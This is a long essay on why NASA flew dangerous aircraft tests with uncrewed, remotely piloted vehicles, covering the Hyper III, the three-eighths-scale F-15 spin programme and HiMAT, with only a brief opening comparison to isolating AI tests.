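# Uncrewed research aircraft for dangerous flight tests, and whether AI can be tested in the same isolation

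## Why some research aircraft fly with nobody aboard, and how

A remotely piloted research vehicle (RPRV) is an uncrewed test aircraft that a pilot flies from a cockpit on the ground throughout its test. NASA has used such aircraft since 1969 for tests that could kill a pilot on board, and for vehicles that would cost too much to make safe for one. The idea followed a run of accidents with crewed aircraft. *Crash Course*, a NASA history of mishaps with uncrewed aircraft (Merlin, 2013), reports that more than two dozen crewed research aircraft and prototypes were lost between 1943 and 1959. More than half of those accidents were fatal.

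Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now attempt something similar by testing their systems' most dangerous abilities inside computer environments that are supposed to have no way out to the real world. Aviation has separated dangerous tests from people for much longer, and its reasons start with the ways an aircraft can get out of control.

### Stalls, spins and flutter

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights, loads and angles within which engineers know it flies safely. A new aircraft starts with a small envelope, and test pilots widen it flight by flight, so somebody has to be the first to fly outside it. Fighter pilots also have a reason to leave the envelope, because in combat they want all the turning ability the aircraft has. Holleman (1976), in *Summary of Flight Tests to Determine the Spin and Controllability Characteristics*, blamed "inordinate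 losses" of aircraft on attempts to use extreme angles of attack.

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle until the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, and then it falls. This loss of lift is called a stall, and it can happen while the engine is running normally.

A departure is the moment when an aircraft stops following its controls, and it often begins with one wing dropping near the stall. The dropping wing meets the air at a steeper angle, which in normal flight would give it more lift and slow its fall. Past the stall, the steeper angle reduces lift, so the wing keeps dropping. Chambers (2010) calls this effect autorotation in *Modeling Flight*, a history of NASA's free-flying models. Autorotation can drive the aircraft into a spin.

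In a spin, the aircraft falls nearly straight down with its wings stalled, turning about a vertical axis. The motion can be steady because two effects balance. The air pushes the nose down, which would help the aircraft fly again, but the heavy nose and tail pull outwards as they swing round the axis, and that raises the nose. AGARD's *Aircraft Assessment and Acceptance Testing* (1980), a lecture series from NATO's advisory group on aerospace research, warned of fast, flat spins from which recovery is impossible after a turn or two.

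Flutter is a vibration that can tear a wing off within seconds. The air bends or twists the wing, which changes the force of the air on it, and above a certain speed each swing makes the next one bigger. In a programme called DAST, NASA modified drones to fly towards that speed on purpose.

### Danger and cost

Most of the early work took place at NASA's Flight Research Center, later renamed Dryden, in the California desert. In *Unmanned Vehicle Systems Experiences at the Dryden Flight Research Facility*, Rezek (1983) traced the need for uncrewed aircraft to 1966, when the Center wanted a way to test aircraft in high-risk flight and rising costs threatened to cut flight testing short. Whenever the Center later used a remotely piloted research vehicle (RPRV), the flight was very dangerous, testing a vehicle fully qualified to carry a pilot cost too much, or both.

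In a lecture for the AGARD series, R. Dale Reed of Dryden gave cost as the first reason NASA had moved the pilot to the ground. Reed said that developing a research aircraft in the conventional way had become prohibitively slow and expensive. Reed's example was wind-tunnel time, which averaged about 1,200 hours for a new aircraft in 1950 and about 12,000 in 1970. Reed thought the size of the investment was discouraging researchers from bold moves into new technology.

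The danger and cost of crewed research aircraft are closely linked, because much of the money goes toward protecting the crew. A pilot needs life support, an escape system, backups for vital equipment, and a long series of tests to show that all of this works. Without a pilot, engineers can build a smaller, simpler vehicle, change it quickly, and accept the risk of losing it.

### The Hyper III

The first aircraft flown this way was the Hyper III, which was about as cheap as a research aircraft can be. It was a slender lifting body, a type of craft that gets its lift mainly from the shape of its fuselage and could in principle glide back from space. It began as a paper study that nobody meant to build, so nothing was known about how it would fly. According to Rezek, it was also not important enough to justify a fully rated vehicle.

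NASA's *Hyper III Lifting Body* puts the construction cost at about $6,500. According to a second NASA account, volunteers at the Center built the aircraft, covering a steel-tube frame with Dacron cloth and adding a sailplane wing. The control equipment was mostly borrowed or left over: two radio receivers for model aircraft, surplus measuring gear from the X-15 rocket plane, and an attitude indicator first developed for the X-15's control room.

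On 12 December 1969 a helicopter towed the Hyper III to about 3,000 metres and released it. Milt Thompson, a NASA research pilot, flew it on instruments from a cockpit on the dry lakebed below. Near the ground Thompson handed over to Dick Fischer, an experienced flyer of model aircraft, who landed it by eye. The flight lasted about three minutes, and the Hyper III never flew again.

Engineers learned from those three minutes that the craft could glide at best four metres forward for every metre of height it lost, rather than the five they had expected. A pilot on board would have been making a first flight with a fifth less range than planned and no engine. But control in roll was much better than predicted.

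The flight also suggested that the cockpit worked better than the model flyer's method. While the aircraft was still swinging under the helicopter, Thompson could see the oscillations on a few instruments and damp them out. Fischer, watching from the ground, had to command large movements to see what the controls were doing. Thompson was as tired afterwards as after a real first flight, and concluded that "responsibility rather than fear of personal safety is the real emotional driver".

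### A remotely piloted flight, step by step

By October 1973 the Center had a far more capable system, which it used to fly an unpowered three-eighths-scale model of the F-15 fighter. The results encouraged officials to go ahead with piloted spin trials. Holleman described each part of the system.

Before the flight, the pilot spent hours on a simulator rehearsing some 40 manoeuvres, because the glide would last only five to seven minutes. A B-52 bomber carried the model under its wing and released it at about 14,000 metres and roughly two-thirds of the speed of sound. Three seconds later the model's controls unlocked and the pilot took over.

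From then on the pilot depended on a telemetry link, the radio connection that carries measurements down from a vehicle and commands up to it. Sensors on the model measured its angles, turning rates, accelerations, airspeed, height and control positions. A transmitter sent these measurements to the ground 200 times a second.

The readings appeared on the instruments of a ground cockpit in a closed, insulated room. The pilot had a stick and rudder pedals with artificial resistance, and a small black-and-white television picture from a forward-looking camera in the model's cockpit. The picture was mainly a fallback. The pilot estimated giving about 90 percent of their attention to one instrument, the attitude indicator. A flight engineer sat alongside, calling out the next manoeuvre and switching control modes.

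Signals from the pilot's stick normally went to a computer on the ground, which combined them with measurements sent down from the model and calculated where each control surface should go. The rules for that calculation are called control laws. A modern fighter carries them on board, but the model's ran on a ground minicomputer with 16,000 words of memory, where an engineer could rewrite them between flights without touching the aircraft. Edwards and Deets explained in *Development of a remote digital augmentation system* (1975) that this let the computer imitate the full-size F-15's own control systems. The wood and fibreglass glider therefore handled as much like the fighter as the computer could make it.

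Commands then went up to the model in batches about 53 times a second, each with built-in checks for transmission errors. Distance added little delay. At a range of 75 kilometres, the radio signals took about half a millisecond to travel down and back up, while the batches were nearly 19 milliseconds apart. However, the link needed a clear line of sight. The horizon limited the range to an estimated 55 kilometres at low altitude and 185 at high altitude, and the model's own wing could block the signal.

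If the computer failed, the pilot could press a button to send stick and pedal signals straight to the model. There were also two transmitting antennas on the ground, but almost nothing else was duplicated. Reed's AGARD lecture shows another backup for later vehicles, a chase aircraft whose crew could take over control.

At about 4,600 metres a series of parachutes opened, and a helicopter caught the model in mid-air with a hook and cable. Later flights ended with a landing on the lakebed. Nobody was aboard the model, but the B-52 that carried it had a crew, and the helicopter had four people aboard. Merlin records that the safety review gave the mid-air catch particular scrutiny. The method removed one person from the most dangerous place in the test but required several others to work near it.

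Unlike an RPRV, a military drone of the period flew a routine that its designers knew well, so an autopilot could do most of the flying and one controller could look after several aircraft. An RPRV flew in conditions where nobody yet knew how it would behave, and Reed argued that a test pilot should stay in charge because a pilot is the most versatile control system available. The drawbacks were that each vehicle needed its own pilot and that the radio link was too exposed to jamming for use in war.

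### Learning to fly from the ground

The Center developed much of this technique on the PA-30, a small twin-engined Piper that always flew with a safety pilot aboard. Its left-hand controls worked electrically, while the right-hand set kept its ordinary mechanical linkage. A pilot on the ground could fly the aircraft by radio through the left-hand controls, and the safety pilot in the right-hand seat could take over at any moment.

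New RPRV pilots began in the PA-30's left seat, flying standard manoeuvres and many landings with a normal view. They then repeated the manoeuvres behind a black drape, seeing only a television monitor. Once they could land confidently that way, they moved to the ground cockpit and flew the same aircraft from there. Rezek reported that all of them made the change without difficulty. Engineers also used the PA-30 to test cameras, lenses and ground-based control laws before using them on an uncrewed vehicle.

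Even so, remote flying was hard on pilots. Einar Enevoldson, who made the F-15 model's first flight, normally had a heart rate below 80 beats a minute even in hazardous crewed tests. Shortly after the model's release, his heart rate jumped to 150, then stayed around 130 for most of the flight. Pilots could not feel the aircraft move, so they had to read every sign of trouble from the instruments one after another and needed longer to be sure of what was happening. Events seemed to rush past, so the Center ran the simulator at 1.4 times real speed before each flight to make the actual flight feel familiar.

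Chambers concludes from NASA's experience that a remotely piloted model can show how an aircraft moves but is a poor tool for judging how pleasant or precise the full-size aircraft is to fly. The remote pilot lacks the physical cues needed to judge this.

### The bill on the ground

In the F-15 project, each model cost just over $250,000, against $6.8 million for a full-size F-15, according to Merlin. This comparison overstates the saving, because the model had no engine and the price covered only the airframe. NASA's own technicians then fitted hydraulics, electronics and other systems, using many parts from retired projects. The cockpit had been a general-purpose simulator, and the computers were already at the Center.

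A team starting from nothing would have had to buy the ground station too. Merlin notes that taking the pilot out of the aircraft may raise spending on ground equipment and staff, and that software may cost more as hardware costs less. Flying with nobody aboard can keep a programme cheap, but doesn't always. Reed's AGARD lecture gives costs from $2,000 for a pair of parachute-borne test craft to $17.3 million for the two HiMAT aircraft, which packed many new fighter technologies into a small airframe.

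Some of the ground equipment, such as a computer or cockpit, can be reused with the next vehicle after a crash, which is rarely true of equipment on board.

### Making a small aircraft move like a large one

Many RPRVs have been subscale models, which are smaller flying copies of full-size aircraft. In a spin, the push of the air balances the pull of the rotating mass, so a model that is too light or has its weight in the wrong places will settle into a different spin, or none. Engineers therefore use dynamic scaling, in which they scale the model's mass and inertia (resistance to being turned) as well as its shape, so that they can convert its motion to full size.

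A model's flight path has the same shape as the full-size aircraft's only if both have the same Froude number, V²/(lg), where V is speed, l is length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Let n be the model's length divided by the full-size length. Since g is the same for both aircraft, V² must scale as n, so speed scales as √n. Time is distance divided by speed, so it scales as n/√n, which equals √n. Turning rates are angles divided by time, so they scale as 1/√n and increase as the model gets smaller.

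The model's mass must keep the same proportion to the surrounding air as the full-size aircraft's. It therefore scales as n³ multiplied by the air density where the model flies and divided by the density at the height it represents. Chambers gives the example of a fighter of about 25 tonnes and a one-ninth-scale model flown at sea level. The model should weigh 34 kilograms to represent the fighter at sea level, and 92 kilograms to represent it at 9,100 metres, where the air is much thinner.

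For a three-eighths-scale model the rules work out as follows.

| Quantity | Model value as a multiple of full size | With n = 3/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | n | 0.375 |
| Speed | √n | 0.61 |
| Time | √n | 0.61 |
| Turning rate | 1/√n | 1.63 |
| Mass | n³ × density ratio | 0.053 × density ratio |
| Moment of inertia | n⁵ × density ratio | 0.0074 × density ratio |

If the full-size fighter takes 3 seconds for each turn of a spin, the model takes 3 × 0.61, or about 1.8 seconds. The pilot on the ground has to recognise the spin and stop it in that shorter time, while also feeling rushed.

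Models rarely match the formulas exactly. Once technicians had installed its instruments and controls, the F-15 model was heavier than planned. Holleman used the density ratio to account for the extra weight. An overweight model behaves like the full-size aircraft in thinner air, so the results represented flight at a higher altitude.

### What a model cannot copy

The rules above leave out two properties of the airflow. The Mach number is speed divided by the speed of sound, and it governs how much the air is compressed and where shock waves form. The Reynolds number is speed times length divided by the air's kinematic viscosity, a measure of its stickiness. It affects where the flow separates from a wing, and therefore when the wing stalls.

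A three-eighths-scale model flying in the same air as the full-size aircraft cannot meet the requirements for dynamic scaling, Mach number and Reynolds number at a single speed. If the full-size aircraft flies at 100 metres per second, the model must fly at 61 metres per second for dynamic scaling, 100 to match the Mach number, and 267 to match the Reynolds number. The last speed is higher because the Reynolds number depends on length times speed, and the model is shorter.

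Engineers have to choose which of these numbers to match. For slow flight they usually match the Froude number and accept errors in the others. This leaves the three-eighths-scale model with about 23 percent of the full-size Reynolds number and a one-ninth-scale model with under 4 percent, which is a good reason to build a large model. When the compression of air matters most, they can match the Mach number instead, but the model then flies too fast for its weight, needs less lift from each square metre of wing, and flies at a lower angle of attack than the real aircraft would. The aircraft's speed doesn't always make the choice obvious. Chambers points out that air can approach the speed of sound over a thick wing at a high angle of attack while the aircraft itself is flying at Mach 0.3.

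The mismatch in Reynolds number is the more worrying one for spin tests because it can make an aircraft look safer than it is. In wind-tunnel tests of a light aircraft, the wing stalled at a much higher angle of attack at full-size Reynolds numbers than at those of a model. A model might therefore enter a steep spin and recover easily, while the full-size aircraft enters a flatter spin at a higher angle of attack and fails to recover.

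Holleman encountered the problem with the F-15 shape. Wind-tunnel tests at a Reynolds number of 0.8 million suggested that the aircraft might lose directional stability at angles of attack between 30 and 35 degrees. In tests at 4 million, the aircraft appeared stable. At 10 million, a region of instability appeared near 35 degrees unless the tunnel crew simulated engine thrust. The set-ups also differed in other ways, so Reynolds number may not explain all the differences in the results, but Holleman concluded that full-size results were "sorely needed".

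These rules also treat the aircraft as rigid. Flutter depends on how a wing bends, so a model built to these rules cannot be used to predict flutter reliably.

Models are still useful. NASA has tested thousands of designs with them, and Chambers judges their record extremely good where researchers could compare it with later full-size flights. A model's result is strong evidence about the full-size aircraft when the airflow is of a familiar kind, and weaker evidence otherwise. Demand is growing for tests that give the weaker evidence. Raju Kulkarni, La Rocca and colleagues describe a revival of free-flying subscale models for unconventional designs, whose behaviour engineers cannot reliably predict from older aircraft. These designs also have no full-size flights yet to show how inaccurate a model might be.

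## Spinning a three-eighths-scale F-15

In April 1971 the US Air Force's assistant secretary for research and development wrote a memorandum about stalls and spins. The service lost aircraft, especially fighters, to them every year, yet comparatively little research was under way. According to NASA's *Where Are They Now*, a short history of the F-15 model, the Flight Research Center spent that spring and summer studying whether a remotely piloted model could help. NASA headquarters approved the flights in November.

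Two Air Force engineers, Robert Woodcock and Robert Weissman, explained how the problem had grown in a paper for AGARD's *Stall/Spin Problems of Military Aircraft* (1976). Managers had turned their attention to space, while the Air Force pursued performance improvements that often made aircraft harder to control at high angles of attack. The accident record was "large and costly". Aircraft also lost height quickly in a spin, and crews of the F-111, a large strike aircraft, were told to eject if it had not begun to recover by about 4,600 metres.

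The first pilot to spin a new fighter may not know which control movement will stop the spin. Woodcock and Weissman pointed out that the motion can be disorienting, and that the right response, such as rolling towards the spin, can feel wrong. Test pilots could learn the right response from a model before they needed it.

Researchers had used small models to study spins for decades, with mixed success. In *Initial Results from Flight Testing a Large, Remotely Piloted Airplane Model*, Holleman (1974) noted that these models had predicted the behavior of some aircraft poorly, notably designs with much of their mass in the fuselage. They also gave little idea of what a pilot would do in the cockpit. A three-eighths-scale model would bring the airflow closer to that around the full-size aircraft, and a test pilot could fly it through a copy of the fighter's control system.

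In April 1972, three months before the F-15's first flight, NASA ordered three models from the fighter's builder, McDonnell Douglas. Merlin gives the contract price as $762,000. Each model cost so much less than a fighter that the Center could plan tests nobody would risk with a prototype.

### A glider with a fighter's controls

The model was 7.15 metres long and weighed about 1,100 kilograms, 43 percent more than dynamic scaling required. It had no engine and at first no landing gear. A flat plate blocked each air inlet, so no air flowed through the fuselage, and the model did not reproduce the engines' thrust or the gyroscopic effect of their spinning parts. The instability seen in the wind tunnel had disappeared when thrust was simulated, so the glider may have been less stable than a powered F-15 at angles of attack near 35 degrees.

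The ground computer could imitate either of the F-15's two control systems. The mechanical system carried the pilot's movements to the control surfaces with hydraulic help. The augmentation system added automatic corrections based on the aircraft's motion and let some control surfaces move further. If the nose swung sideways faster than a set rate, the computer switched back to the mechanical system, because automatic corrections could worsen a departure from controlled flight.

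If the radio signal failed for half a second, a simple autopilot levelled the wings. For more serious problems, NASA relied on the recovery parachutes, which would open on the pilot's command, or if the radio link was lost, the model flew too fast or it sank below about 4,570 metres.

The radio link did cause trouble. According to *Development of a remote digital augmentation system*, a badly adjusted receiver made the pilot's instruments unusable on the second flight. A weak command signal later forced the team to abandon two flights, and on the sixth flight it triggered the autopilot. Engineers traced the weak signal to several faults, chiefly a ground antenna pointing slightly the wrong way.

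A flight plan that Holleman published shows how much the team tried to fit into one descent from the B-52.

| Height (metres) | Planned angle of attack | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 13,710 | −3° | Release from the B-52 |
| about 14,000 | 7° | Move the tail back and forth at a range of frequencies |
| 13,710 | 7° | Turn on the full augmentation system and make a sudden control input |
| 13,410 | 20° | Hold the stick fully back |
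| 12,800 | 32° | Make short control inputs to measure stability |
| 11,890 | 70° to 90° | Force a departure |
| 9,140 | 25° | Begin recovery |
| 7,620 | 70° to 90° | Force another departure and recover with a small parachute |
| 4,570 | – | Open the recovery parachutes |

Testing progressed just as quickly in the early flights. In the first four, pilots made 63 manoeuvres to measure stability and control, and engineers successfully analysed 51 of them. By the end of the fourth flight, the model had reached the greatest lift its wing could produce. A crewed programme would normally approach that point in small steps, and Edwards and Deets said an approach "this aggressive" would not usually be attempted with a pilot aboard. That caution would have been justified, because on some flights the model swung to angles nobody had planned, and Holleman thought a less forgiving aircraft might have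 gone out of control.

### Forcing the model to spin

The F-15's shape made the model hard to spin. On the third and fourth flights, the pilots held the stick fully back and fully to one side, but the model stayed under control. Attempts on the fifth flight, using the extra control movement of the augmentation system, also failed to produce a spin. Some early attempts produced only a steep spiral dive, which ended soon after the pilot applied recovery controls or the small parachute opened.

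NASA then moved the model's centre of gravity back to roughly the rear limit for the full-size aircraft. This let the pilot hold a steady angle of attack of about 40 degrees, up from 32. Meanwhile, engineers and pilots used the simulator to find a sequence of control movements that would produce a spin. The model first spun on its seventh flight, and it spun twice more on the eighth.

To start a spin, the pilot rolled the model upside down, pulled it through into a vertical dive and waited for the right airspeed. The pilot then pulled the stick back suddenly, with full rudder one way and full roll control the other. In the first spin that Holleman described, the load went from zero to four times the force of gravity in about 0.4 seconds. The pilot then eased the stick forward, because the F-15's control system allowed more roll control with the stick near its middle position.

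Holleman recorded 15 spin attempts. Six produced upright spins and five produced inverted ones. Two ended in post-stall gyrations, which are uncontrolled motions that do not settle into a spin, and a device called a stall inhibiter prevented the other two. These counts are weak evidence of how often an F-15 would spin by accident, because the pilots used manoeuvres that Holleman considered potentially abusive to a full-size aircraft.

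The pilot never accidentally lost control of the model with the augmentation system on, but did so several times in a simpler research mode while trying to hold a steady angle of attack. In one case near 30 degrees, the automatic roll correction pushed the nose sideways, which caused more roll and then a larger correction. Lowering the nose stopped this cycle.

### Two upright spins

Holleman looked for spins that would continue with the controls centred, because these do not depend on what the pilot is doing. The measurements are all converted to full size, so the model turned faster than the reported rates.

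The clearest case began with the model turning at about 100 degrees a second, at an angle of attack near 80 degrees. When the pilot centred the controls, the rotation slowed to about 60 degrees a second and the angle of attack fell to about 61 degrees. The model then made seven steady turns of about five seconds each before the pilot began the recovery.

A flatter spin, at about 80 degrees and three seconds a turn, appeared on several flights. On the first of these, the model fell about 120 metres per turn, or some 2,400 metres a minute. The pilots were usually still holding controls that drove the rotation, but the motion seemed steady during one short spell with the controls centred, so Holleman called this a "possible" basic spin. On the simulator, a similar spin continued for five minutes with the controls centred, from 12,200 metres to below 1,520.

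Tests of a 13-percent-scale model at NASA's Langley Research Center gave further evidence of two upright spins. In one spin, the model's rotation peaked at about 110 degrees a second, at an angle of attack of about 80 degrees. With the controls centred, it settled to 60 degrees a second at an angle of attack of about 60 degrees. Tests in Langley's spin tunnel, where a model spins in a rising stream of air, also indicated two upright spins. Because the results agree, it is unlikely that either spin was a quirk of one model or test method. However, all three methods used models, and no full-size spin results were yet available for comparison.

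Some of the flight measurements also depended on the simulator. At extreme angles of attack the airspeed probe stopped working properly, so Holleman's team estimated the speed from the nearly constant air pressure seen in simulated spins. They needed that speed to correct the measured angles.

### Getting out of a spin

The best way out of an upright spin was to apply full roll control towards the spin and rudder against it. At these angles of attack, roll control also pushed the nose sideways, in the opposite direction to the roll, so applying it towards the spin slowed the rotation. The rudder contributed almost nothing to the recovery. In one flight, 17 degrees of rudder helped drive the model into the spin, yet the recovery was just as strong with 2 degrees.

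The position of the stick also affected recovery. In one flight, the pilot pushed it too far forward while trying to recover, so the control system cut the available roll control. The spin went on for six or seven turns, and the model lost about 140 metres of altitude on each turn. In another flight, the pilot kept the stick close to neutral and applied full roll control, and the model recovered in less than two turns. A pilot in a real F-15 could easily push the stick too far forward too, since that is a natural way to lower the nose.

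Inverted spins were easier to stop. The rudder was the main control that started them, and the model usually recovered in less than a turn once the pilot centred the controls. But the roll control was linked to the rudder, and the link reversed direction depending on whether the stick was forward or back. Roll control could therefore move the rudder the wrong way unless the pilot also centred the stick from front to back. The model lost roughly 240 to 270 metres of altitude in each turn of an inverted spin.

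### A device to discourage spins

The stall inhibiter was part of the F-15's augmentation system. As the angle of attack rose from 13 to 23 degrees, it moved the tail by up to 7.5 degrees to push the nose down. It also responded when the nose was rising quickly. The pilot could still reach a high angle of attack but had to pull much harder, which served as a warning. NASA could turn the inhibiter off in the model and so directly compare flights with and without it.

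In *Evaluation of an Envelope-Limiting Device Using Simulation and Flight Test*, Petersen (1976) compared three ways of entering a spin on the simulator, trying each ten times with the inhibiter on and ten times with it off.

| Entry | Spins with inhibiter off | Spins with inhibiter on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, at normal load | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Hard pull-up from a dive | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
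| Roll on to one side, then let the nose fall | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The inhibiter often made the aircraft oscillate out of the spin before the spin had developed. It worked less well in the last case because engineers had designed that entry to avoid the quick nose movements the device responded to. Petersen cautioned that the comparison was only qualitative.

Petersen counted three attempts to spin the aircraft in flight with the inhibiter on, and none succeeded. Holleman listed only two but concluded that the device "effectively prevented" spins, which is too strong a claim for so few flights. Two of Petersen's three attempts used the sideways entry, and Holleman described one with the hard pull-up. If the simulator's spin rates also applied in flight, all three attempts would have failed by chance about one time in nine. The evidence supports the claim that the inhibiter made spins less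 likely.

### Correcting the simulator

The simulator was essential to the programme, but its first spins were wrong. Pilots and engineers thought they looked right until Holleman's team compared them closely with the flights. The team then fed the control movements recorded in a real spin into the simulator, expecting it to reproduce the motion. But small errors at the start grew, and soon the recorded movements no longer suited what the simulated aircraft was doing.

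The team again had a pilot fly the simulator and compared the results with flight records. They updated the simulated airflow with flight data and slightly changed the value for how strongly the air resists a sideways swing of the nose. In a later comparison, both the simulated and the real spin peaked at about 122 degrees a second and took three seconds a turn. The simulated roll rate was still too low, at 67 degrees a second compared with 100 in flight, and the simulated recovery took about 15 percent longer than the real one.

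The team had adjusted the simulator with data from the same flights, so this agreement isn't independent proof that the simulator was right. The simulator was good enough for practising spins and exploring conditions between those already flown, but it would have been weaker evidence about an aircraft of a different shape.

### What remote flying did to the pilots

The pilots learned each flight plan in 15 to 20 hours on the simulator, yet Enevoldson's heart raced on the first real flight. In comments that Holleman published, Enevoldson wrote that a simulator pilot needs only superficial evidence that things are going well, but a pilot flying a real aircraft wants much more. Enevoldson blamed the heavy workload on how slowly that evidence reached the ground cockpit.

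Enevoldson suggested speeding up the simulator. Bill Dana practised at 1.4 times real speed before flying the fourth flight, and agreed that the faster simulation was more realistic.

According to Merlin, Dana also noticed that in crewed research aircraft he worried until just before launch and then settled down to fly, but with the model he was calm until launch and tense until the recovery was over. Like Milt Thompson after the Hyper III flight, Dana felt the strain despite being in no physical danger. Enevoldson took satisfaction in the results, "but it wasn't fun".

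Holleman also warned that remote pilots were noticeably less aware of the model swinging to an unplanned angle. This didn't matter much with the F-15 model because it was docile, but Holleman thought engineers would have to take explicit steps to keep a less forgiving vehicle within safe angles.

### The danger of catching the model

The mid-air catch still put the four people in the helicopter at risk. They had to hook a small parachute that flew above the main one. The main parachute was then supposed to come free, leaving the model hanging from a cable.

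On 10 July 1974, at the end of the ninth flight, the main parachute stayed attached to the model. It pulled hard on the helicopter and dragged cable off the winch. The crew tightened the winch brake until the cable broke. They did not use their emergency cutter, and the helicopter was not damaged. The model landed under the parachute, but a faulty switch had disabled the system that should have released the parachute on impact, and the wind dragged the model almost 400 metres across the desert.

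Investigators found that the crew chief had assembled the parachute's release mechanism incorrectly and that an inspector had missed the error. The manufacturer's design allowed the part to be assembled the wrong way, and the instructions were spread over several documents. The usual inspector was ill, and the mechanic who knew the system best had moved to another project. The Air Force helicopter crew had already had the same failure but had not told the NASA team.

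Helicopters were not always available, so the team also prepared to land the model by parachute. The safety committee accepted winds of up to 10 knots for these landings, although the consensus was that winds above 5 knots would probably drag the model. The chairman noted that the model's survival was "not a committee responsibility". It would have been much harder to separate the vehicle's survival from the pilot's safety in a crewed aircraft.

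The next failure came on the 14th flight, on 16 October 1974. The recovery system was designed to tip the model from nose-down to level while it hung from the main parachute. To gain flying time, engineers had moved this step from 35 seconds after the start of the recovery to 23. It now happened almost exactly when the main parachute opened, and the combined force twisted a link out of its holder. The main parachute came off. The model fell under the small parachute, hit the ground at about 30 metres a second and was badly damaged. NASA replaced it with the second model.

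On that model's second flight, on 16 January 1975, the towline broke below the helicopter about 900 metres above the ground. Tom McMurtry, the pilot in the ground cockpit, saw from the instruments that the model was flying free and upside down. He rolled it upright and glided it straight in to the desert, where it hit a Joshua tree and a ridge beside a dirt road but survived. Merlin's account gives no cause for the break.

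Of 16 attempts at mid-air recovery, 13 succeeded. A failure rate of nearly one in five might be tolerable for an uncrewed model, but each attempt also exposed the helicopter crew to danger. After the July accident, investigators had called for a formal hazard analysis of future programmes, because launch and recovery would still involve crewed aircraft. NASA adopted a simpler approach based on McMurtry's landing, fitting the model with skids and landing it on the dry lakebed from then on. This removed the need for the helicopter catch, though the B-52 that launched the model still carried a crew.

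### What the full-size F-15 gained

The first series of flights ended in December 1975. NASA brought the model back in 1977 as the Spin Research Vehicle and flew it until July 1981 to study how the shape of a fighter's nose affects spins. The two programmes included 52 free flights in total.

By then the Air Force had gone ahead with crewed spin trials of the F-15. Merlin writes that the model's results encouraged officials to do so. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean the trials depended on the large model, because the smaller Langley model had also shown that the aircraft was hard to spin. Woodcock and Weissman reported that early flights of the full-size F-15 showed a substantial improvement at high angles of attack, and they credited its designers' attention to the problem.

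R. Dale Reed, the Dryden engineer, argued in 1974 that the programme would be a "tremendous bargain" if it saved a single F-15. The preface to the AGARD proceedings, which gave an outside view, called remotely piloted models promising but said they had to be made simpler and less expensive.

Merlin believes something close to this happened in the early 1980s. The model flights had shown that an F-15 with an airspeed boom mounted off-centre on its nose might suddenly depart from controlled flight in a turn as the angle of attack increased, an effect known as "yaw-trip". The Air Force test pilot John Hoffman later had such a departure in an F-15C with an offset boom and new fuel tanks fitted closely against its fuselage. According to Merlin, a review of the model's results quickly identified the boom as the cause and ended fears of an expensive redesign.

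The evidence that the boom was to blame is strong. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *March 28, 1983*, Hoffman began a series of 27 flights that day in an F-15C with the boom removed. The flights proved that the boom, not the tanks, had caused the trouble, which removed the threat of severe restrictions on the aircraft in service.

The evidence that the model led investigators to the boom is weaker. The Air Force account does not mention the model, and Holleman's 1976 summary does not report a departure caused by a boom, although the later nose-shape flights may have revealed one. Merlin relies on the recollection of Richard Hallion, a historian who attended the briefing after Hoffman's flight, and also refers readers to an official Air Force history. Hallion was well placed to know, and investigators may have learned from the model where to look. But the Air Force still made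 27 crewed flights to settle the question, so the evidence does not firmly support Merlin's conclusion that this one "save" probably paid for the whole programme.

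## HiMAT: trying many untested fighter technologies at once

HiMAT, short for Highly Maneuverable Aircraft Technology, was a 44-percent-scale version of a fighter that existed only as a design, whereas the F-15 model was a copy of a real fighter. NASA and the US Air Force started the project in 1973 to find out how several new technologies would work together in one aircraft. According to Landis's Air Force history, *Rockwell HiMAT (Highly Maneuverable Aircraft Technology)*, the competition narrowed to Grumman, Douglas and Rockwell International. Rockwell won the contract in August 1975 and built two vehicles, which NASA flew 26 times between July 1979 and January 1983.

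Engineers can learn a good deal about a new technology by testing it on its own. Putnam and Robinson (1984), in *Closing the Design Loop on HiMAT (Highly Maneuverable Aircraft Technology)*, argued that managers worry more about combining several. The compromises needed to fit them together may cancel the benefits, and unexpected problems may appear late, when they are expensive to fix.

### Turning at 8 g

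In an 8-g turn, an aircraft's wings produce lift equal to eight times its weight. A fighter can reach a high load for a moment by giving up speed or height, but HiMAT's designers wanted it to hold 8 g at Mach 0.9 and 7,620 metres. In a steady turn the engine's thrust has to equal the drag, so:

load in g = (thrust ÷ weight) × (lift ÷ drag)

A designer can therefore fit a stronger engine or get more lift for each unit of drag. Putnam and Robinson reported that HiMAT had twice the lift-to-drag ratio of existing fighters when its wings were producing high lift. NASA's fact sheet *HiMAT* (2002) states that an F-16 could sustain about 4.5 g at the same height. At about 280 metres per second, going from 4.5 to 8 g shrinks the turn's radius from roughly 1,800 metres to 1,000.

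Rockwell first designed the full-size fighter, then shrank it around a small jet engine that was already in production. To turn comparably, the small vehicle needed the same thrust per kilogram and the same weight per square metre of wing as the fighter. Wing area shrinks with the square of the length, so the weight had to as well. A 7,700-kilogram fighter scaled this way would weigh about 1,490 kilograms, and HiMAT weighed about 1,530 at launch. Dynamic scaling would have required less than half that weight at the same height, so HiMAT would have been a poor model for spin tests. The match was also imperfect for turning, as Rockwell had to change the wing's outline and lower the height for the 8-g turn from 9,140 metres to 7,620, where the air is denser.

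### The technologies

HiMAT had canards (small lifting surfaces ahead of the main wing) and winglets (fins at the wingtips). A digital system controlled the engine, and computers moved the control surfaces.

The wing and canards were mostly carbon fibre set in epoxy resin. The material is stiffest along its fibres, so engineers can control how it bends and twists under load by choosing which way the fibres run, a technique called aeroelastic tailoring. Rockwell arranged the fibres so that in a hard turn the wing twisted as it bent, lowering its front edge towards the tip. The air there could then follow the surface at a higher angle of attack. In cruising flight the wing would untwist into a shape with less drag.

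The 8-g turn required 9.5 degrees of twist at the wingtip. Rockwell hoped to get 7.5 degrees from bending and build in the other 2, but its engineers could get only 5.5 from bending. They had to build in the other 4, which stayed in the wing during cruise. Part of the trouble was that NASA wanted a modular aircraft with replaceable outer wings, so nearly all the twist had to come from the outer panels. Money ran short, and nobody ever fitted a different wing.

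HiMAT also had reduced natural stability. In a conventional aircraft, the centre of gravity is far enough forward that the nose returns by itself after a disturbance. The control surfaces have to counteract this tendency in a turn, which adds drag. Rockwell designed HiMAT to fly with its centre of gravity so far back that the aircraft would be unstable, and relied on computers to correct its motion continuously.

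### Skipping the usual tests

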